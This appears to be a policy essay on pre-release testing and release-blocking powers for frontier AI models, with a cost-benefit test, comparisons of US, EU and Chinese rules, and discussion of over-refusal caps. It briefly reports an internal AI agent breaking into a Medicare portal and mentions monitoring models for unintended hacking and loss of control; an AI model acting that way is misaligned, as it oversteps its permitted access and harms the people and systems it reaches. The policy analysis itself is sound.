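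A minimum standard helps when companies would otherwise take too little care, but makes matters worse when they already take too much. Where a standard and liability should be combined, the best standard is again below the level of care society wants, because liability leads companies to take the remaining care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the proof needs one additional, mild assumption.

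These results bear on proposals to replace some liability with certification. Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees, in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Certification would then have to induce some of the precaution that liability induces in Shavell's model, so its standard would need to be stricter than one backed by lawsuits.

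### A test with numbers

The four factors indicate which tool to prefer, but not how much prevention is worth. For a test before release, a simple calculation gives a rough answer. It needs seven quantities:

- q is the share of releases that are dangerous.
- H is the harm a dangerous release would do if nobody responded.
- R is the share of that harm that a later response can avert or undo.
- s is the share of dangerous releases that the test catches.
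- f is the false-positive rate, the share of safe releases that the test wrongly flags.
- B is the cost of wrongly holding back a safe release, to the developer and to its would-be users.
- C is the cost of testing one release.

Prevention is worth its cost when

q·s·(1−R)·H > (1−q)·f·B + C.

The left side is the average harm the test prevents per release. It includes only harm that a later response would not have averted, because the company would still have to respond to whatever the test missed. The right side is the average cost of holding back safe releases, plus the cost of the test.

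In a hypothetical case, 1 per cent of releases are dangerous, each dangerous release causes $10 billion of harm, and a response can undo half of it. A test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous releases then prevents an average of $40 million of harm per release. If the test costs $5 million and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe releases, with each wrong hold costing $200 million, the average total cost is $24.8 million per release, so prevention is worth its cost. If only 0.5 per cent of releases are dangerous, the test prevents $20 million of harm at a cost of $24.9 million, so it is not. The break-even point is about 0.62 per cent.

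The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Figures | Harm prevented per release | Cost per release | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $40 million | $24.8 million | Yes |
| Half as many dangerous releases (q = 0.5%) | $20 million | $24.9 million | No |
| Nothing can be undone (R = 0) | $80 million | $24.8 million | Yes |
| Nearly everything can be undone (R = 0.9) | $8 million | $24.8 million | No |
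| Test catches half as many (s = 0.4) | $20 million | $24.8 million | No |
| Test flags twice as many safe releases (f = 20%) | $40 million | $44.6 million | No |

The case for prevention is much stronger when the harm is hard to reverse. If a shopping assistant shows the wrong price, the seller can refund the customer, so R is close to 1 and an expensive test is hard to justify. R is close to 0 if somebody uses a model to make a pathogen, or if a thief copies a model's weights. Anna's picture is in between, because the network can delete it but her colleagues may have saved it. Compensation does not raise R, since it pays for the harm without undoing it.

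The quality of the test matters just as much. With the original figures, out of 10,000 releases the test would stop 80 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones, or about twelve safe releases for every dangerous one. Prevention is still worth its cost because each dangerous release would do $5 billion of lasting harm. Holding back every release would stop all the dangerous ones without testing, but on average it would cost $198 million per release to prevent $50 million of harm. A poor test has a similar problem, so the case for prevention depends on how well real tests predict harm.

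The calculation also shows why a company might not run a worthwhile test voluntarily. Suppose the company bears the whole cost of testing and of wrong holds. With the original figures, it would save money by skipping the test if it expected to pay for less than about three-fifths of the lasting harm. Its share can easily be smaller than that, because it may not have enough assets to cover the harm or some victims may never sue.

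### When nobody knows the odds

The weakest point in the calculation is the estimate of q. People have misused image editors many times, so developers can estimate how often it happens, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. Tran describes this as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can give reliable odds, and concludes that prevention alone is not enough and that governments should prepare better for the harm it fails to stop.

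One response is to calculate the value of q above which a test is worth its cost, then judge whether the real value is plausibly higher. With the invented figures, officials would only need to decide whether more than about six releases in a thousand are dangerous. But if the possible harm is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to about one in 16,000. Experts who disagree about whether the real figure is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 would then reach opposite conclusions, and no existing evidence could settle the disagreement. Because the threshold falls as the assumed harm grows, it becomes easier to justify almost any test with a guess about q.

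Weil points out that every policy for reducing AI risk, not only regulation, depends on some estimate of the risk. Under his own proposal for near-miss damages, a jury would have to put a figure on a catastrophe that did not happen. But the jury would have seen one failure, whereas a regulator acts earlier and with less evidence. This is a disadvantage unless the first failure is catastrophic.

The regulator may also know too little to choose a good test. Kolstad and colleagues assumed an authority that makes no mistakes, and acknowledged that mistakes would complicate their case for using both tools. Weil argues that no rules except a ban on models above some level of ability could make arbitrarily capable AI safe. If officials test for the wrong danger, s is close to zero for the danger that matters, while developers still pay for the test and for mistaken holds.

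That is a strong argument against relying only on a regulator's rules, but a weaker one against testing. A test can be worth running even if it doesn't make a model safe, and with the original figures it would break even if it caught about half of the dangerous releases. Testing also produces evidence about q, which improves later decisions. Tran describes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems, as a way for regulators and companies to discover risks that ordinary assessments miss.

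### Precaution and innovation

Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that when a possible harm is severe and irreversible, a regulator should not delay acting because of scientific uncertainty, even about the odds. Kolstad and colleagues, whose model gives this view some support, suggest that rules set in advance might be the right tool on their own for a harm so new that its effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic, because a lawsuit over it would have almost no chance of success.

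The principle is less helpful when holding a product back is also dangerous. A model that helps doctors diagnose cancer earlier might save lives, and deaths during a delay are as irreversible as any other loss. The calculation includes these losses in B. If a wrong hold cost $500 million instead of $200 million, the original test would cost $54.5 million per release and would no longer be worth running. Precaution is most persuasive when the worst outcome of a release is far worse than the worst outcome of a delay.

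Weil argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation slows innovation at least as much as liability does, because some rules will be too strict and others too lax. As an example, he says regulation almost entirely stifled American nuclear power, even though it is much safer than coal or gas. If AI brings benefits that its developers cannot charge for, he would rather subsidise those benefits than let developers impose risks on everyone else.

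Liability can hold back innovation too. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), the article Weil was answering, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worried that strict liability might do so. They saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, safety standards set in advance can help by reducing the risk of litigation. They conclude that in some situations a company that meets the standard should be free from liability altogether. That supports a bargain like Ball's, provided the standard is good.

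Much of the cost to innovation depends on how long a wrong hold lasts. Suppose again that only 0.5 per cent of releases are dangerous, so that the test prevents $20 million of harm per release. If a faster review halved the cost of a wrong hold to $100 million, the test's total cost per release would fall from $24.9 million to about $15 million, and the test would be worth running. Lawmakers who worry about innovation could set short deadlines for reviews and give developers a quick appeal instead of abandoning the test.

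## What the law requires before a model is released

American and European laws on frontier models require each developer to decide how it will look for catastrophic dangers, write down its method and follow it. They differ mainly in how closely anyone else checks. None of them prescribes a test with known error rates, like the one in the last section's calculation. China does set pass marks, though mostly for political and social content.

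The table runs from the lightest binding duty to the heaviest proposed one, then adds two arrangements that don't fit on that scale.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom they cover | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | $1 million per violation |
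| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | An independent auditor, yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | The developer, outside evaluators under a voluntary code, and the Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
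| US FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Three tiers of developer, by revenue and spending | A yearly auditor; for the largest, also a licensed assessor | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Six companies | An auditor each company hires | None |
| China, security assessment | In force | Generative AI services open to the public in mainland China | The provider or a firm it hires, then the regulator | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

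### Publishing one's own rules

A frontier AI framework is a developer's own published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. For example, a framework might require twenty biologists to spend two days before each release trying to get the new model's help with making a dangerous virus. If more than four of them got substantial help, the company would hold the model back.

California already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will from January. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, shows that they closely match. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights,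 and who inside the company is responsible. The developer chooses the content, so it could replace the twenty biologists with three of its own employees and still comply, as long as it then did what it had written.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside involvement. In the example, the public would learn that the company had run the biology test and roughly how it came out. A developer with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue would not have to run or report such a test.

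A duty tied to release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. The state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to send the authorities a summary of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

SB 53 and RAISE mainly make a company's own promises enforceable. Several developers published frameworks before any law required them to, and could abandon them at will. A large developer that skipped a biology test promised in its framework would now break California law. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

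The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. In the last section's hypothetical, wrongly holding back one safe model cost $200 million, so a developer that compared only these two figures would release the model and pay the fine. It might worry more about publicity, because customers, employees and journalists can compare its published rules with what it did.

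Lawyers disagree about the scope of New York's law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers only models whose computation cost more than $100 million, and that its definition of catastrophe starts at 100 victims instead of California's 50. Latham & Watkins describes the key definitions as materially identical in all three states. Latham is probably right about the amended law, because the $100 million and 100-victim figures match the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments.

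### Auditing obedience

Illinois goes further. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire one.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts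 of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

In the example, the auditor would check that the company had recruited twenty biologists, given them two days and counted the results honestly. If five of the biologists had got substantial help and the company had released the model anyway, the auditor would have to report it. The auditor would have no reason to ask whether two days is long enough, or whether four successes out of twenty is already alarming.

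*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance with its own framework. The two law firms describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The difference is slight here, because the Act requires a developer to follow its framework and names the subjects the framework must cover, but sets no standard for how good the framework's rules must be.

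Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit as premature, because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit's task, checking compliance, is modest because experts still disagree about what counts as safe. I find this reply fairly convincing for the audit Illinois chose.

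 It would be much weaker for an audit of whether the rules are any good.

Latham & Watkins expect the pool of auditors to be small at first, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the companies. Vague wording in the frameworks is another obstacle to auditing. The NYU centre points to existing commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company cannot break. According to the centre, New York's legislature initially passed a similar audit rule but dropped it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

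A yearly audit also checks compliance after the fact. If a developer skipped its biology test in February 2028, the auditor might not report it until the following winter, by which time millions of people could have been using the model for months. The audit deters companies from skipping tests, but it does not stop a particular release.

### Europe's duty to evaluate

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must do more than follow its own framework. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately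 try to make the model misbehave. A developer whose two-day biology test lagged well behind the best current practice could therefore breach the Act even if it had followed its own framework.

The Act does not define the state of the art. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A developer that does not sign the code must show that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

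That chapter requires signatories to examine four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The American laws have no equivalent of the manipulation category. A signatory must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, using tiers based on what the model can do and leaving a margin of safety. It may put the model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable.

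The company then explains its judgement in a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the risks examined, the evaluation results, the safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched in good time and found nobody suitable.

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. The company does not need a licence, and the Office does not have to approve the report, or even finish reading it, before the release.

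The public sees less of this in the EU than in California. The AI Office gets the report almost unredacted, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A regulator with the full evidence can judge it better than the public can judge a summary, but outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is doing that.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine the developer. The fines can be much larger than American ones. A company with $50 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how strict it will be about a developer's choice of tests.

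### Auditing adequacy

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would submit that choice to a licensed outsider. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, with duties that increase with the developer's size.

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets three tiers of developers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below. All frontier developers would publish a transparency report when they release a model. "Large" developers, those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would also publish a framework and hire an auditor each year. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period,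 would also need a licensed assessor. The large tier would cover a laboratory that has spent billions but has little revenue, which the states' $500 million revenue test leaves out.

The yearly audit closely resembles the Illinois one and checks whether the company has substantially complied with its framework. The licensed assessor (an "independent verification organisation" in the bill) must judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. In the biology example, the auditor would count the biologists, while the assessor would consider whether twenty people working for two days could reveal what a determined group might do in six months. The assessor could conclude that the company had fully followed its rules but that the rules were poor.

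The bill's sponsors narrowed this duty over the summer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have required one licensed body to check both compliance and adequacy for every large developer. The July bill keeps the adequacy assessment only for very large developers, so a company with $3 billion in revenue over three years could satisfy the duty with a compliance audit alone.

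#### Benefits against catastrophe

The bill sets an unusual standard for the adequacy audit. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits and puts its chance of contributing to a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 1,000. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At one in 50, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. As in the last section's calculation, the result depends on odds that nobody can estimate well.

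Because the standard compares totals, it can also let a company omit a cheap safeguard. If $100 million of extra filtering would halve the chance of catastrophe in the passing case, it would save an expected $5 billion, fifty times its cost. But the model already passes without the filtering, and an assessor need only recommend the changes required to reach the acceptable level. The engineering standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which Teichmann finds in the AI Act's high-risk rules, would normally require the filtering.

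The bill does not settle how to count benefits either. If a rival already sells a model nearly as good, the new model may add little, but its total sales could look like a large benefit. Much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers, while anyone might suffer the catastrophe. But the standard does require an assessor to consider what people lose when a company holds back a useful model, which a rule based only on risk would not.

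#### How an assessment would work

The assessor would report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its report would have to mention any material limit on that access. The assessment would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases.

If a report finds weaknesses and recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must send a supplementary report within seven days. The department can also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious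 incident.

These reports are due on a regular schedule, regardless of when models are released. A developer could release a model a week after one report and not have to assess it in a scheduled report for nearly six months, although a material change in the meantime could prompt a supplementary report.

The fines of up to $1 million a day apply to procedural failures, such as not hiring an assessor, refusing it access, not responding to its report, or misrepresenting the response. The part of the bill on independent verification sets no fine for a poor assessment or for declining a recommended correction. A company that responded on time with an inadequate plan would face publicity and an unfavourable opinion on file with the government. If a failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would also have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model by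 emergency order.

The department must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to be careful and to record their doubts. But the bill also shields licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so liability would do little to make them careful. Since the developer chooses its assessor, a firm with a lenient reputation might also attract clients until something went wrong. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether assessors are independent of the industry.

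The system would also be slow to start. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would not need an assessor until a year after the first one with room for clients was licensed. If officials took the full 180 days, the requirement would take effect about 18 months after enactment at the earliest.

### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). By September the government had not published the framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged it to do so and objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier systems.

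On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether models hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

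The accord had no dates until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the same date, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

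On paper, the accord's audit is more ambitious than the Illinois one, since the auditor should assess whether the controls work as well as whether the company followed its rules. It also comes a year earlier. But each company has to hire its auditor up to a month before its minimum standards are due, and it writes those standards itself. The accord provides no penalty, and its published terms don't require the auditor's findings to be made public. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim of deceiving consumers, though that use of consumer law is untested.

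The accord could still matter if it produces experienced auditors before Illinois requires them in 2028. Illinois can also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the state finds the standards substantially equivalent. The accord lacks the detail and legal force to qualify easily.

### Pass marks in China

China's government has included numerical criteria in the test, which American and European legislators avoided doing. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to complete a security assessment and registration before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The measures do not apply to models that a company only develops or uses internally.

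The details come from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, and its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but providers registering a service have to satisfy officials who use it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. They include content that undermines "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, as well as discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Helping somebody to make a pathogen is not a category of its own. Under TC260-003, whose approach the national standard carries forward, the provider builds banks of test questions and samples from them:

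| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

People must review a sample of 1,000 answers, and the provider must check further samples with keyword searches and classification software. Reviewers must also find at least 96 per cent of a random sample of 4,000 items from the training data acceptable.

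The cap on refusals is the most interesting part to compare with Western law, because it means the rules limit false positives as well as false negatives. In a sample of 300 questions, it allows 15 wrongful refusals. The questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, which a cautious provider would be most tempted to refuse to discuss at all. The American and European rules on frontier models have no comparable limit, so a developer could satisfy all of them with a model that refused every question about biology.

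A 5 per cent limit is still generous. At that rate, the image editor in the earlier example would have wrongly refused about 500 of its 9,990 harmless requests to stop nine or ten fake nudes. Everyday questions are easier than those in the test bank, so a model that just passes should wrongly refuse fewer than 5 per cent in ordinary use. But because the sample is small, a model that wrongly refused 7 per cent of questions like those in the test bank would still pass by luck about one time in ten.

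The provider may run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and must send the results to the provincial internet regulator with its application. Officials can test the model with their own questions before registering it. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their assessments. A provider that breaks the rules faces warnings, orders to correct the problem or suspension of the service, as well as penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

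With fixed numbers, a provider knows exactly what it has to achieve, and results are easy to compare. This works here partly because a test question about a banned political topic can substitute for a real user's question, and reviewers can recognise an unacceptable answer. Setting a pass mark for a biology test is harder, since nobody can safely check whether the model's help would have produced a working virus. The provider writes its own question banks, so it has some control over how hard the test is.

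## Who can stop a release, and on what finding

A developer that gets an alarming test result can still release the model unless somebody has the power to stop it. In the biology example, the company promised to hold its model back if more than four of twenty biologists got substantial help with a dangerous virus. Suppose eight do, and the company releases the model anyway. California could fine the company for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 gives no official the power to block the release, and New York and Illinois also rely on fines.

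Several American proposals would fill this gap, and a European Union law already does. They differ in who makes the decision and what evidence they require.

| Rules | Who decides | What must be shown | Who has to show it | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (bill) | Nobody weighs the risk; the ban is automatic | That the developer did not take part in federal testing | The government, when it seeks a fine | No special appeal |
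| Senate draft (unpublished) | The federal government | That the model is unsafe; details unsettled | Unsettled | The company can challenge a block |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department | A judge must agree before any block |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary, at a hearing in the department | Review only after a final order |
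| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission | That a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | Review afterwards |

### Taking part without passing

S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a release gate. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill tracker's summary, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to give the department any material it requested, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part in the programme, and publishing an open-source model would count as deploying it. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, whereas most laws of this kind set only a maximum.

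However, Hawley's bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. In the biology example, the department could run its own classified tests, conclude that the model was dangerous and tell the developer, which could still lawfully release it. Officials would know about the danger but would need another law to act on it. The bill treats this arrangement as temporary. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards or licensing and options for extreme cases, including nationalisation.

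The bill's effect would also depend on what "taking part" means. If a developer must wait for the results, a slow department could delay a harmless model for months. If it only has to hand over the materials, it could release the model before anyone has tested it. The bill has not left committee, and it will lapse in January 2027.

### The Senate draft

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the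 senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

The two powers would complement each other. In the biology example, the secretary could ask how the company had dealt with the eight successes before deciding whether to block the model. A company with no good answer would already have breached its duty. Because the company would have to explain its safeguards, officials would not have to find every weakness themselves.

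*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had not published any text or settled how strong the blocking power would be. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election.

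### What Anthropic asked for and what it drafted

Anthropic has put forward two versions of a blocking power. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, going beyond both existing law and the proposals then before Congress. The accompanying framework, from Anthropic (2026), described four violations that could justify action by a government agency:

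- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- Its independent evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested several ways to prevent abuse of this power and left the choice to policymakers. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy, perhaps with temporary restrictions in an emergency. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

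The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and reach the casualty or damage thresholds in California's law. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

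So the threshold rose from a "significant" risk to an imminent one, and going to court became mandatory instead of optional. A missing report or an unqualified evaluator would no longer be enough to block a release. The bill may be broader than the framework in one respect, because the department would make its own case to the court. Under the framework's strictest option, officials could not act if the evaluator had wrongly cleared the model.

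According to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would consider every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to take into account how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim argues that the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk.

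The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the company's experts testify that the eight biologists could have found the same help in textbooks, the government's experts disagree, and the judge cannot tell who is right. Under Anthropic's bill, the government loses and the release goes ahead. If officials could block the model first and defend the decision later, the model in the same case would usually stay off the market, at least for a while.

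Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared the arrangement to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers and said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison is poor because some AI accidents cannot be undone, and that even under workplace law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill's limits on state law and says it is open to discussing the blocking standard and the risk threshold.

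Anthropic's concern about abuse is serious. An official could use a blocking power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, and a six-week suspension could cost a developer a lot even if it eventually won in court. Requiring a judge's approval in advance is one possible protection, but the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on short deadlines and written reasons.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

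Section 8 of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use matters because it would cover agents like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

#### The referral

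The process could start with the licensed assessor that every very large developer would have to hire. If the assessor determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Time spent reaching that determination does not count toward the deadline. The Secretary may also act without a referral, which matters for smaller developers that have no assessor. But the Secretary does not have to act on a referral or explain a decision not to.

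#### The provisional order

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. Ordinarily the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for these steps, the Secretary can skip them, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer the chance to fix the problem.

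The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can apply only to particular users, uses or means of access, or it can allow the model to operate only with certain safeguards. In the biology example, the Secretary might let vetted laboratories use the model and keep it from the public. The order must state what would end it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the hearing is a weaker check than review by an independent judge.

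A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

#### The final order

A final order requires a full written finding, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts. The public gets a redacted version, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

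The developer can ordinarily go to court only at this stage. The federal district court in Washington would ask whether the order was "arbitrary, capricious" or unlawful. If the Secretary had sound reasons, a judge who would have decided differently may still have to uphold the order. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

If the Secretary blocks a model for 45 days and never issues a final order, no court can review the decision except on constitutional grounds. Officials could use this to delay a launch they disliked without defending their reasons before a judge. Congress could prevent this by allowing quick court review of provisional orders while keeping them in force.

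#### Rescission and penalties

The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, once its stated conditions are met or the imminent risk has gone. A developer can apply to have it lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The penalty for disobeying the order is up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who does so wilfully. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

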